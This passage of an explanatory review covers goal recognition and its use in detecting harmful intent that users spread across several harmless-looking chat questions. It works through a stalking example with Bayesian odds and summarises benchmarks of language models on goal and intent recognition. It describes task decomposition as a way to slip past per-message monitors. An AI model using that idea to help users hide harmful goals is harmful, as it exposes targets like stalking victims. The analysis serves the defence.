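# Goal Recognition in Language Models and the Detection of Escalating Harmful Intent

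## What is goal recognition, and why might detecting harmful intent depend on it?

Goal recognition is the task of working out what a person or other agent is trying to achieve from some of their actions or questions. People do this all the time. For example, someone who sees a cook chop an onion and fill a pot might guess that the cook is making soup. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied the task since the 1970s, at first to build programs that could answer questions helpfully, and later for other uses, such as detecting intruders on computer networks.

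Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, give the old task of goal recognition a new use. An assistant answers questions from many people whose purposes it cannot see. Most of those purposes are harmless, but a few users want help with something that would hurt somebody, and some of them ask for it in pieces so that no single question reveals their intent. It seems that an assistant can notice this only if it can work out what the questions are for. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* points out that most research on recognising goals and plans has dealt with people who act openly, while hostile agents work covertly among a large population of harmless ones. The central question here is whether skill at recognising open goals carries over to hidden ones.

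### Four terms and one train station

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) define the problem formally in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. The recogniser receives a description of the domain (which actions are possible and what each one changes), the starting situation, a finite set of candidate goals, and an ordered series of observed actions. One candidate is the true goal, and the recogniser must rank the candidates or give each a probability. It may see only some of the person's actions, with gaps anywhere in the plan. If the whole plan has *m* actions and the recogniser sees *k* of them, the observability is 100 · *k*/*m* per cent. The experimenter knows *m* in a laboratory problem, but in a conversation at most the user knows it.

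Plan recognition means inferring the sequence of steps as well as the goal. In the kitchen example from *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026), making soup breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. A goal recogniser only has to infer that the cook is making soup, while a plan recogniser also works out which steps the cook has taken and which remain. Many authors use the two terms loosely, and older papers on "plan recognition" are often about inferring the goal alone.

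*Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) draws most of its examples from an information clerk at a train station, who helps passengers board or meet trains. In one, a passenger asks, "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" The clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7," giving the gate although the passenger asked only for the time.

Intent classification, which sorts a message into one of a fixed set of types, would label the passenger's question as one about departure times, and "6:15" would be a complete answer. Goal recognition infers that the passenger wants to board a train rather than meet one. Plan recognition also infers the steps (find the gate, be there by 6:15, get on), which shows that the passenger needs to know the gate as well as the time. Theory of mind is the broadest of the four abilities. *A Survey of Theory of Mind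 in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) defines it as the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour, and traces the idea to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper on chimpanzees. The clerk uses it when supposing that the passenger does not know the gate, or wrongly believes a train will leave tonight. In the second case, the helpful reply is that there is no train until tomorrow.

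A system can recognize plans without using theory of mind. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering* criticizes earlier question-answering systems for assuming that the user and the system share the same beliefs about which actions are possible and what those actions do. A passenger who wrongly thinks a platform ticket is valid for travel will ask questions that fit no correct plan, so the clerk has to work out the mistaken belief to understand them.

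*Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (Allen and Perrault, 1980) and *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) describe how the clerk's inference works. When people plan, wanting a result leads them to want an action that produces it, and wanting to perform an action leads them to want whatever it requires. Plan inference runs these rules backwards. If the clerk believes the passenger wants something done, the passenger plausibly wants its effect. If the passenger wants some condition to hold, they plausibly want to do whatever it makes possible. So the clerk infers from the question that the passenger wants to know the departure time, and from this that the passenger wants to catch the train.

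None of these steps is certain, and several usually apply at once. Perrault and Allen therefore had their program, which simulated the clerk, build many partial plans and score them. A plan lost points if it included an action whose requirements were currently unmet, that the person could not perform, or whose effect already held. That last penalty explains why "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, because the speaker already knows the answer to the literal question. The program also started from the goals it expected passengers to have and looked for a point where the two chains met. With only two expected goals, a fragment is enough to identify the right one. "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" has no verb, and 3:15 could be an arrival or a departure, but a train *to* Windsor leaves the station, so the passenger wants to board.

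This works because there are only two candidate goals, the clerk knows both in advance, and the passenger has every reason to make the question easy to interpret.

### When the observed person is unaware, helpful or hostile

Perrault and Allen noticed that a hearer can infer a speaker's goal whether or not the speaker intends them to. Suppose somebody asks, "Can you tell me the secret?" The hearer may take this as only a yes-or-no question, infer that the speaker wants to know the secret, and reveal it to be helpful. Or the hearer may recognize that the speaker meant them to make this inference, in which case the speaker has made a request.

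Later writers made this difference a standard distinction, which they usually credit to Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, a chapter on why users expect a question-answering system to respond to goals they have not stated. In keyhole recognition, the observed person does not know that anyone is watching and does nothing to help or hinder. In intended recognition, the person acts to make the plan easier to read, as people ordinarily do in conversation. Qin and Lee (2004), in *Attack Plan Recognition and Prediction Using Causal Networks*, describe a third setting, which they call adversary recognition, in which the person tries to escape detection or mislead the observer.

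*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) uses the example of a network intruder who may want to steal information or deface a web page, among other goals. The recogniser has a plan library, a stored set of recipes for reaching each goal. The recipe for theft is to survey the system, break in, gain administrator rights, take the data and wipe the traces. Earlier work had assumed that the recogniser sees every action, but Geib and Goldman's recogniser also infers actions it did not see. If reports show the intruder gaining administrator rights but no break-in, a break-in must have happened unseen, because the later step depends on it. Likewise, the recogniser can infer an unseen clean-up from deleted logs.

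They then gave their program two observations, a break-in and some deleted logs, and let it add at most three unseen actions. It found nine sequences that would explain the evidence. Two fitted only theft, two fitted only vandalism, one fitted either, and four fitted an intruder with two goals at once. Theft and vandalism came out equally likely, so the program could not identify which harm was coming, even though it had reasoned correctly about a hostile agent.

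The method also has an important limit for conversations, which is that it allows for missing reports but assumes the reports it receives are true. Geib and Goldman conceded that this assumption is doubtful in hostile settings, but thought a standard model of noisy observations would deal with the problem. That seems optimistic when people lie, because lies are deliberate rather than random. A user can leave out some questions and give false reasons for the ones they ask.

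A person typing to an assistant can be in any of these positions. Many users explain what they want and why, which is intended recognition. Others just ask, as they would with a search engine, leaving their goal unstated but not hiding it. Users with a concealed goal deliberately make it hard to infer. An unstated goal and a concealed one may look identical from the words alone, and a recogniser that does well on unstated goals has not yet been tested on users who are working against it.

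### Escalation, decomposition and four questions

Harm can build up over a conversation in two ways. In escalation, the requests move step by step towards something harmful, and an observer can in principle see this by comparing the latest message with the first. In decomposition, someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. These requests can come in any order and need not become worse over time, because the harm comes from combining them.

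Consider a user who asks an assistant four things in a single conversation:

1. How do people-search sites work (the sites that compile addresses and phone numbers from public records)?
2. What can background details in photos reveal?
3. When is a certain person, whom the user names, usually at the gym?
4. Can a tracking tag, the coin-sized kind that people attach to their keys, go unnoticed?

The user gives no reason for any of this. Their goal could be to check their own exposure online, trace a relative, serve court papers, or stalk someone.

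The question about people-search sites fits all four goals. So does the one about photos, though it fits somebody tidying up their own accounts slightly better. The gym question fits two of the goals poorly, because a person checking their own exposure has little reason to ask about someone else's timetable, and a person who has lost touch with a cousin would more likely ask for an address. A process server, who has to hand papers to somebody in person, might want to know the timetable. A process server has no obvious need to ask about the tracking tag, but the worried user may fear that someone has slipped one into their bag. Stalking is the only one of the four goals that easily explains every question. This is an impression rather than a calculation, and it would weaken if stalkers turned out to be very rare among people who ask such things.

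The example combines escalation and decomposition. The messages escalate somewhat, from general curiosity to a named person to covert tracking. Decomposition is more prominent, because an assistant that judged each message alone would probably see nothing wrong with the first two and have at most a mild doubt about the rest.

### Five conditions

The four questions are connected by the purpose they serve, so an assistant that never considers purpose cannot connect them. This is the argument that detecting this kind of harm depends on goal recognition. It is plausible, but there are two possible alternatives. A monitor, a separate model that reads the conversation and flags suspected harm, might learn that talk of people-search sites followed by talk of hidden tags tends to lead to harm, without inferring what the user wants. Or the assistant might give everyone the same careful answer about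 tracking tags, and so not need to infer anyone's goal. Where neither alternative is available, goal recognition protects someone only if five conditions hold: the evidence is in view, the harmful goal is among the candidates, belief in that goal updates as the questions accumulate, that belief crosses some threshold in time, and the response then changes.

Evidence goes missing in conversations much as it does on networks. The user may have read about people-search sites elsewhere and ask only the last two questions. If a user asks each question in a separate session, this condition fails completely, because no session contains anything to connect.

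The formal problem guarantees that the true goal is among the candidates, but a chat assistant isn't given a list of candidates. Qin and Lee made the same complaint about network security, where a defender cannot assume that the library covers every strategy an attacker might use. Leaving out innocent goals is also a problem. For example, the four goals above don't include hiding from a violent former partner. Someone with that goal might want to know when he is at the gym, so as to stay away, and whether he could have planted a tag, and could ask the same four questions word for word.

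A language model's broad knowledge may make it worse at updating its guess about a user's goal. Gusmão and colleagues observe that a model which relies only on what it already knows will give much the same answer however much evidence arrives. "Checking their own exposure" is a sensible guess after the people-search question, but the recogniser should have dropped it by the gym question. The recogniser must also handle interruptions. Zhang and colleagues describe a cook who has picked up and chopped an onion and then picks up a plate, a step that appears in no recipe for soup. A strict recogniser rules out soup at that point, whereas one that works with probabilities can keep it as the most likely goal. A recogniser faces the same problem when a user asks for a pasta recipe between the photos and the gym.

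Timing is another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues note that early evidence is often too weak to separate competing goals, and in the example the strongest evidence comes last, after the assistant has answered three questions. Geib and Goldman show how a recogniser can at least estimate how far along a plan may be. If an intruder can have taken at most two unseen actions and the recogniser detects a break-in, the intruder has taken at most three actions. Stealing the data is the fourth step of the plan, so the data is still safe. A conversation has no such limit, because the user may have done any number of things before typing the first message.

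The last condition reverses what the railway clerk does. Perrault and Allen treat inferring a person's goal and adopting it as separate steps, and their clerk does both, working out that the passenger wants to board and then helping. An assistant facing a stalker has to infer the goal but refuse to adopt it, which goes against the helpfulness that made inferring goals worthwhile. It may infer the goal correctly and still answer the question about the tag in full if the inference doesn't affect its reply.

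## How can a series of questions be turned into a probability for each goal?

That stalking fits the four questions better than the other goals do was only an impression. To turn it into a number, an observer needs two quantities for each candidate goal. The base rate, written P(G), is how common the goal is among all users before the conversation starts. The likelihood, written P(O | G), is how probable the observed questions O are if the user has that goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, combines them:

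P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

The constant α scales the probabilities of the candidate goals so that they add up to one. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) build their method on Bayes' rule in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. They take the base rates as given and treat the likelihoods as the difficult part.

A likelihood requires a model of how people pursue goals, and the formal problem described earlier provides the parts of that model. Gusmão and colleagues write the problem as ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩, where Ξ is the domain, I is the initial state, 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals and O is the observed actions. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines a state as a set of facts, a goal as a set of facts to bring about, and a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where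 the goal holds.

In the stalking example, 𝒢 contains four goals and O contains four questions. The initial state is harder to specify because it would have to record what the user already knows. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the observer knows the initial state completely, but an assistant has almost no information about it.

### Matching questions to known plans

The oldest approach starts from a library of plans, like the recipe for data theft in Geib and Goldman's work. The recogniser finds every recipe that contains an observed action, then keeps only those that can also account for the next action. Kautz gave this approach a logical theory, first with James Allen in 1986. The theory assumes that the library is complete, so every observed action must belong to some recipe in it. The recogniser can then deduce whatever the remaining recipes have in common without choosing between them.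 If only soup and pasta remain, it can conclude that the cook is making a hot meal.

Suppose the library holds one recipe for each of the four goals, and only the stalking recipe includes both the gym timetable and the hidden tag. The people-search and photo questions fit all four goals. The gym question rules out the user checking their own exposure and the one tracing a relative. The tag question rules out the process server, so the recogniser deduces that the user is a stalker. It would reach the same conclusion even if only one user in a billion were a stalker, because it ignores base rates. The conclusion also depends entirely on the library being complete. If the library also had a recipe for hiding from a violent former partner that fit these questions, the recogniser could conclude only that the user is either stalking someone or hiding from such a partner.

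Libraries also handle people with two goals badly. A process server might want the gym timetable for work and separately worry about a tag in their own bag, and no single recipe covers those questions. Ramírez and Geffner point out that it is often unclear when plans for two separate goals together make a plan for both. Deciding this generally requires a description of the domain, which a list of recipes does not contain.

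### Comparing what each goal would cost

Recognition by planning replaces the stored recipes with a planner, a program that uses a description of the domain to work out an efficient sequence of actions for any goal. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) kept a candidate goal if at least one of the most efficient plans for it contained the observed actions in order. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016), written in 2009, showed how to translate a library of recipes into a planning problem, so recognition by planning can also handle problems defined by a library.

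The 2009 rule assumes that people never waste a step. The 2010 paper illustrates the problem with this assumption using a walker on an 11 by 11 grid, who starts in the middle of the bottom row and could be heading for any of six goals, A to F. Straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves have length √2. The walker reaches E by a path that is not part of a shortest route to any of the six goals, so the 2009 rule eliminates all of them, including E.

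The revised method compares two costs for each goal. The planner finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood then comes from the difference:

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β · Δ(G, O))

The positive constant β sets how strongly people prefer efficient plans. If the observed actions are a detour for someone with goal G, Δ is positive and the ratio is below one. If avoiding those actions would be a detour, Δ is negative and the ratio is above one. If every plan for G includes them, Δ is minus infinity and P(O | G) is one. Because the two probabilities sum to one, P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ)).

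After six steps of the walk, the cost of reaching A is 7 + 3√2, about 11.2, along the observed path and 1 + 5√2, about 8.1, another way. The difference is roughly 3.2 for A but only 0.8 for C. With β set to 1 for illustration, the likelihood is about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so if the two goals were equally common to begin with, C is now between seven and eight times as probable as A. Doubling β makes C about ninety times as probable, so the result depends heavily on β, which somebody has to choose.

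The 2010 method's comparison with plans that avoid the observations also separates goals that the 2009 rule cannot. Suppose a walker who can move only horizontally or vertically takes a first step up. One goal lies straight above, one above and to the left, and one above and to the right. The step fits a shortest route to each goal, so the 2009 rule keeps all three. The 2010 method ranks the goal straight above first, because it is the only one for which any other first step would have been a detour.

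Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains, one of which adapts a plan library by Geib and Goldman for a hacker attacking a network. That domain had an average of 15 candidate goals. When only a tenth of the hacker's actions were visible, the true goal was always among the most probable, with an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. When half the actions were visible, no other goal tied with it. A puzzle about spelling words with blocks was harder. With a tenth of the actions visible, about six of the 20 candidate words tied for most probable.

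These are good results for people who behave as the model assumes. Ramírez and Geffner sampled the hacker's actions from optimal plans and gave every goal the same base rate. Their hacker had a harmful goal but never wasted or hid a step. The method also compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. If only one of a goal's four optimal plans contains those actions, the method still gives them a 50% probability under that goal.

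The main problem in a conversation is that an idle question takes only a few seconds, whereas walking the wrong way takes effort. A user who skips a useful question can also usually find the answer elsewhere. Δ is therefore close to zero for every goal, and every goal explains the questions about equally well.

### Counting the steps that every plan needs

Running a planner twice for each goal is slow. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, Ramírez and Geffner's program took between 20 and 35 minutes on average for each block-word problem. Pereira and colleagues avoid most of this work by finding each goal's landmarks, the facts that must be true at some point in every plan for that goal. Their recogniser extracts each candidate goal's landmarks once, then computes the fraction that the initial state and the observed actions establish. Landmarks often have to occur in a certain order,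 so seeing a late one implies the earlier ones, which fills some of the gaps in the observations.

In their example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, reading from the top down. The observer sees the person lift E off A and put it on D. That brings the total to six of the ten landmarks for RED, five of ten for BED and five of eleven for SAD, so RED leads. The two actions help BED just as much, since both words need E on D. RED is ahead because of the starting arrangement, in which R is free on the table and D is on top of B.

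A refined version gives more weight to landmarks that fewer goals share. A landmark counts fully if it belongs to one candidate and half if two candidates share it. RED now scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. SAD now ranks above BED, even though SAD needs A on top of D and the person has just put E there. Scores like these can rank candidates quickly, and Gusmão and colleagues use the method as a baseline for language models, but the scores are not probabilities. Pereira and colleagues also leave out base rates.

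They do prove that if the recogniser sees every action accurately, the true goal always ranks first, possibly in a tie. The proof assumes that the true goal is among the candidates and that no candidate goal contains another. When one goal is a step towards another, the method favours the nearer goal until the person goes past it. Escalation often involves goals related in this way. For example, finding an address completes the goal of someone tracing a relative but is only a step for a stalker, so a landmark count would favour the innocent interpretation until the questions went beyond the address.

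Questions also make poor landmarks. A stalker has to know where the victim will be, so that knowledge is a landmark, but the stalker can get it without asking an assistant. The absence of a question is therefore weak evidence about what the user is doing.

### How people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people infer goals in much the same way as the 2010 method. In their model, an observer assumes that others plan rationally, with some noise, and uses Bayes' rule to work back from their actions to their goals. The model also has a constant β that governs how reliably people choose the best action. Ramírez and Geffner, who worked independently, note that Baker's version needs an unbroken record of actions from the start, while theirs allows gaps.

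Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched 99 short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The experimenters compared these ratings with four models. In the first, the alien keeps a single goal. In the second, it may change its goal after any step, with probability γ. In the third, it may have a subgoal along the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move. The model with changing goals fitted the ratings best, with γ at 0.25.

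In some mazes the wall had a gap. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people judged the goal just behind the wall much less likely than when the alien took the same path in a maze with a solid wall. An alien heading for that goal would have used the gap. The gym question is similar. A user worried about their own exposure would have asked what strangers could learn about their own habits, so a question about someone else's habits is evidence partly because the user didn't ask about their own.

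The rule of thumb is equivalent to setting γ to 1, so the goal may change completely after every action and earlier actions carry no information. A filter that judges each message separately works the same way. Some forgetting is reasonable because people change the subject, but it weakens the connections that an observer needs to detect decomposition. The maze results show that people can combine evidence over a whole path when they can see the candidate goals and nobody is trying to mislead them, but they don't show how well people infer a stranger's purpose from text.

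### Bayes' rule and the stalker

For a calculation, suppose that one user in 10,000 wants to stalk somebody, and that a stalker is three times as likely as any other user to ask each question. Both numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this example. The sum is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each question multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

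odds after *n* questions = (1 / 9,999) × 3ⁿ

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The table gives the result for this base rate and two others.

| Questions asked | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 87% | 40% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 95% | 66% | 16% |

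With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, five suspicious questions bring the probability to about 2.4%. An assistant that refused everyone who asked those five questions would turn away about 41 harmless users for each harmful one. The probability rises to 40% after eight questions and 66% after nine. If the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten, reaching the same probability takes about two questions more or fewer.

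The stalking example has only four questions, which leaves the probability at 0.8%. The questions also wouldn't all be equally strong evidence. Suppose the questions about people-search sites and photos are no more likely from a stalker than from anyone else, and the questions about the gym and the tag are each nine times as likely. The combined ratio is still 81, so the final probability is the same, but the probability stays at 1 in 10,000 until the third question. For the probability to reach one half after four questions, each would have to be ten times as likely from a stalker.

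If the four goals instead have equal base rates, as in Ramírez and Geffner's experiments, stalking starts at 25%, and four questions, each with a likelihood ratio of three, raise it to 96%. The same questions and likelihoods gave 0.8% in the earlier calculation. A recogniser that performs well on a test with equal base rates could therefore raise many false alarms among real users, unless someone corrects for how rare the harmful goal is. The right base rate also depends on who uses the service, and would presumably differ between a general chat assistant and a tool for licensed investigators.

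### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the questions are independent once the goal is fixed, so that one question does not make another more or less likely. But questions in a conversation follow from each other. Somebody who has just learned that photos can give away a location may ask how, whatever their goal. The assistant can also prompt a question. If its reply about people-search sites mentions tracking tags and the user then asks about them, that question is weaker evidence about the user's goal. If nine questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, the formula gives a probability of 66% when it should be 2.4%.

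Treating the questions as independent can also understate the evidence. A question about somebody's gym timetable is a little odd, and so is one about hiding a tag, but together they are far more worrying than their separate ratios suggest. The correct calculation would use the probability of each question given the goal *and* everything the user has already asked, which requires likelihoods for whole conversations.

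The formula also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If there is instead a 25% chance after each question that the user picks a new goal, at random according to the base rates, then the probability of stalking after nine questions is about 18%. The 25% comes from aliens in mazes and is not an estimate for conversations, but the example shows how much the assumption matters.

The method also requires a complete list of candidate goals. The constant α makes the probabilities of the listed goals sum to one, so if the true goal is missing, its share goes to the others. Suppose that five users in 10,000 are hiding from a violent former partner and ask each question as often as a stalker would. After nine questions, the probability of stalking is about 15% with this goal on the list and 66% without it. With the full list, more questions of this kind can never raise the probability above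 one in six, because both groups ask them equally often. Only a different kind of question could distinguish the groups, such as how to find a tag in one's own bag.

One possible fix is to add "something else" to the list of goals. Someone must then estimate how likely a user with an unspecified goal is to ask each question, which is hardly easier than listing the goals. Leaving out a harmful goal may matter less, because the recogniser may assign the user a different harmful goal. For example, a burglar might also want to know when a person is at the gym, and a recogniser that classified the burglar as a stalker would still have detected harmful intent.

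Finally, the calculation treats the likelihoods as known, and small errors in them compound. If each question is only twice as likely from a stalker, nine questions give a probability of about 5%. If each is four times as likely, they give 96%. In a maze, a planner can derive the likelihoods from the cost of each step. Baker and colleagues note that many earlier probabilistic methods either took them as given or estimated them from a large set of observed behaviour. Estimating them for conversations would be laborious. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million conversations contain only about a hundred with the harmful goal. Someone would have to identify those hundred, and few of them would include any particular question. A user who hides the goal also chooses questions that harmless users ask, which pushes the likelihood ratios towards one.

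## How well do language models recognise a goal from partial evidence?

A language model's training text describes people pursuing all sorts of goals, so the model may have learned something like the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. It might then be able to judge how well some actions fit each candidate goal without a plan library or a planner. Gusmão and colleagues tested this by giving four models the kind of problem that the planning and landmark methods solve.

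The test problems came from four domains. Blocks World involves spelling words from the top down with lettered blocks. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots has very long plans and many objects. Campus is the easiest, with short plans and only two candidate goals. Problems had about 14 candidate goals on average across the domains. The models saw 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the person's actions, which came to about three to 21 actions.

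Each prompt set out the formal problem in full but gave no worked examples. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to one, then list the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. An answer counted as accurate if the list included the true goal. Precision was one divided by the length of the list for an accurate answer and zero for an inaccurate one, so an accurate list of five goals had a precision of one fifth.

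The observed actions were a random sample from the whole plan, so even a model that saw only 10% of the plan's actions might see a revealing late step. An assistant sees a conversation in order from the beginning, which makes the goal harder to recognise if the most revealing questions come last, as they do in the stalking example.

The table compares the models with the landmark method when they saw the fewest actions and when they saw all of them.

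| Recogniser | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 100% | Goals listed at 10% | Goals listed at 100% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 32.1% |
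| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, was the most accurate language model at every level of evidence. Given whole plans, it solved 158 of 163 problems, against 161 for the landmark method. That difference is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers ran each problem only once. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, improved with more evidence but stayed well behind, while GPT-4o was no more accurate with whole plans than with the least evidence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing, so its scores mostly reflect failures to answer in the required form.

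### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy counts a problem as correct if the true goal is anywhere on the recogniser's list, so a recogniser that always lists every candidate goal scores 100% without narrowing them down. At 10% of actions, GPT-OSS is more accurate than the landmark method, at 67.3% against 44.8%, but it lists nearly five goals where the landmark method lists one or two. Precision is the share of problems a recogniser would get right if it had to pick one goal at random from its list. The landmark method's precision is higher, at 39.4% against 27.6%, and it stays ahead until the models are given the full plan.

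Given 10% of the actions, the landmark method beat random guessing by a wider margin than GPT-OSS did. A Blocks World problem has about 20 candidate words. GPT-OSS listed 6.6 of them on average and included the true word 63.1% of the time, roughly twice the rate for random lists of that length. The landmark method included the true word 44.3% of the time, with lists that would succeed by chance only about 6% of the time.

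Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When GPT-5.4 saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%, its accuracy fell from 47.3% to 37.1%, but its lists shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%. The extra evidence helped it make more specific guesses, though many of them were wrong.

Campus is another example. GPT-4o scored 100% at every level of observation, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign that general knowledge is enough when there are few goals and the vocabulary is familiar. But with 10% of actions observed, GPT-4o listed an average of 1.9 of the two goals, and its precision was 53.3%, about the same as tossing a coin.

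### Prior expectations and new evidence

A recogniser can get the right answer by relying on prior expectations, meaning what it would guess before seeing any actions, or by integrating evidence, meaning that it changes its estimate as actions arrive. In terms of Bayes' rule, a recogniser that uses only prior expectations reports P(G) whatever the observed actions O are. A test can tell the two apart by keeping the goal fixed, adding evidence and checking whether the answers improve. Gusmão and colleagues predicted that models relying on general knowledge would do reasonably well with few actions and then stop improving, and they interpret GPT-4o's flat accuracy this way.

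This is only partly convincing. GPT-4o kept the same accuracy in Blocks World while shortening its lists from 5.3 words to 2.0, so it must have used some of the evidence. It is also unclear how general knowledge could help a model predict which word somebody will spell with blocks. Some of GPT-4o's prior expectations came from the order of the goals in the prompt, since it tended to favour the first one listed.

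The distinction matters for detecting harm. If one user in 10,000 is a stalker, a model that always guesses that the user is harmless will be right 9,999 times in 10,000 without reading the conversation. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations would not reveal the problem, which would show up only if somebody tested the model on harmful conversations of increasing length and found that its estimate did not change.

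### How the models went wrong

The clearest case of a model failing to use evidence is GPT-4o in Dock-Worker Robots. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% when it saw 10% of the actions to 25.0% when it saw all of them, about 52 per problem. With all the actions, it listed an average of 1.9 of about seven candidate goals, so choosing that many at random would have done just as well.

Other errors come from overconfidence on little evidence. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-5.4 saw someone put O on W and then lift R off P. Four candidate words, including POWER and COWER, have an O directly above a W, and one of the four was the true goal. The evidence supported a tie between several words. GPT-5.4 identified all four but chose PAW, which is not among them, on the grounds that lifting R had uncovered P. Spelling PAW would mean undoing the first move.

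The models also gave reasons that contradict their scores. In another problem, GPT-4o saw 70% of the actions and correctly noted in its explanation that A was now on W and T on H. Yet it gave a score of 1.0 to MOW, which requires O to be on W, although neither M nor O had moved. This may be partly because the format asked for scores before explanations, so the explanation could not affect the scores. The mismatch also means that a model's plausible explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, which is a problem for anyone checking why a monitor flagged a conversation.

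Models also had trouble when actions were missing from the evidence. Suppose the evidence shows someone lifting one block and then picking up another, which is possible only if they put the first one down in between. GPT-5.4 worked around a gap like this and found the right word. On a different problem, GPT-OSS treated the actions as nonsensical and gave all 21 words the same score. Qwen 3.5 labelled one such sequence impossible and stopped there. The prompt didn't mention that actions might be missing, so clearer instructions might prevent some of these failures. A chat assistant would need to allow for missing actions without being told, because users get information from many other places.

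In one problem, someone put U on T and then C on U to spell CUT, which completed their plan. GPT-5.4 ranked CURT above CUT because it took the tower to be part of something bigger. The landmark method makes the opposite mistake by favouring the nearer goal. In a conversation, GPT-5.4's mistake would be like treating someone who has found a lost cousin's address as a stalker halfway through a plan.

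GPT-OSS did better than GPT-5.4 in these results, but the comparison may not be fair. GPT-OSS produced between about 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, roughly six to nine times as many as GPT-5.4. GPT-4o needed only about 900 tokens to write its scores and explanation, so GPT-OSS probably did most of its reasoning before it began its answer. If so, asking for scores before the explanation constrained GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o more than it did GPT-OSS. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the other models would improve if they explained their reasoning first.

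### Everyday messages and phone actions

Ordinary messages give vaguer evidence than Blocks World, where the observer knows exactly what happened and which goals are possible. The same words can also serve several purposes. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) turns 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about what a speaker or writer intends. The texts include banking enquiries, customer support conversations, hateful posts, propaganda and citations in scientific papers. For a citation, the right answer might be that the author cites a paper to use its methods. Each question has up to ten options, and the F1 score penalises both missing a right answer and choosing a wrong one.

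None of the 20 models reached 60% on the full set of 12,909 questions, while Yin and colleagues estimate that people would score about 81%. On a harder set of 470 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 11.7%. Random guessing scores 15.2%, and 17 of the 20 models scored lower.

The poor results on the harder set are difficult to interpret. Yin and colleagues built it from questions that every open-source model had got wrong, so those models were bound to score badly on it. Selecting questions this way also tends to pick out those with doubtful official answers. The human estimate is based on scores and levels of agreement reported for the original datasets, not on people answering the 470 questions. Results on the full set are therefore a better guide, and they suggest that models infer intentions from a short text moderately well, but worse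 than people.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on more than 260,000 of their questions, its score on the full set rose from 38.1% to 70.5%. When they repeated the training with one of the 12 subject areas left out each time, the median gain on the missing area was only about two points. The model seems mainly to have learned how each dataset's creators label things, though Yin and colleagues describe the result as strong generalisation. A model can understand why someone wrote a message and still choose a different label from the dataset's.

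IntentGrasp does not test inference from accumulating evidence, because the model sees one complete text and answers once, even when the question is based on a dialogue. Some questions also resemble the intent classification that would have labelled the train passenger's question as one about departure times. A model could do well on those questions without working out what the person is ultimately trying to achieve.

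Actions on a phone are closer to the planning problems because they form a sequence that nobody has labelled in advance. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used phone activity logged with consent from 90 people in March and April 2024. When the phone detected a switch between apps, it prompted the person to note briefly what they were doing, such as ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app. Software turned each tap, swipe or typed entry into a sentence, and the models had to split a stream of these sentences into separate intentions and describe each one.

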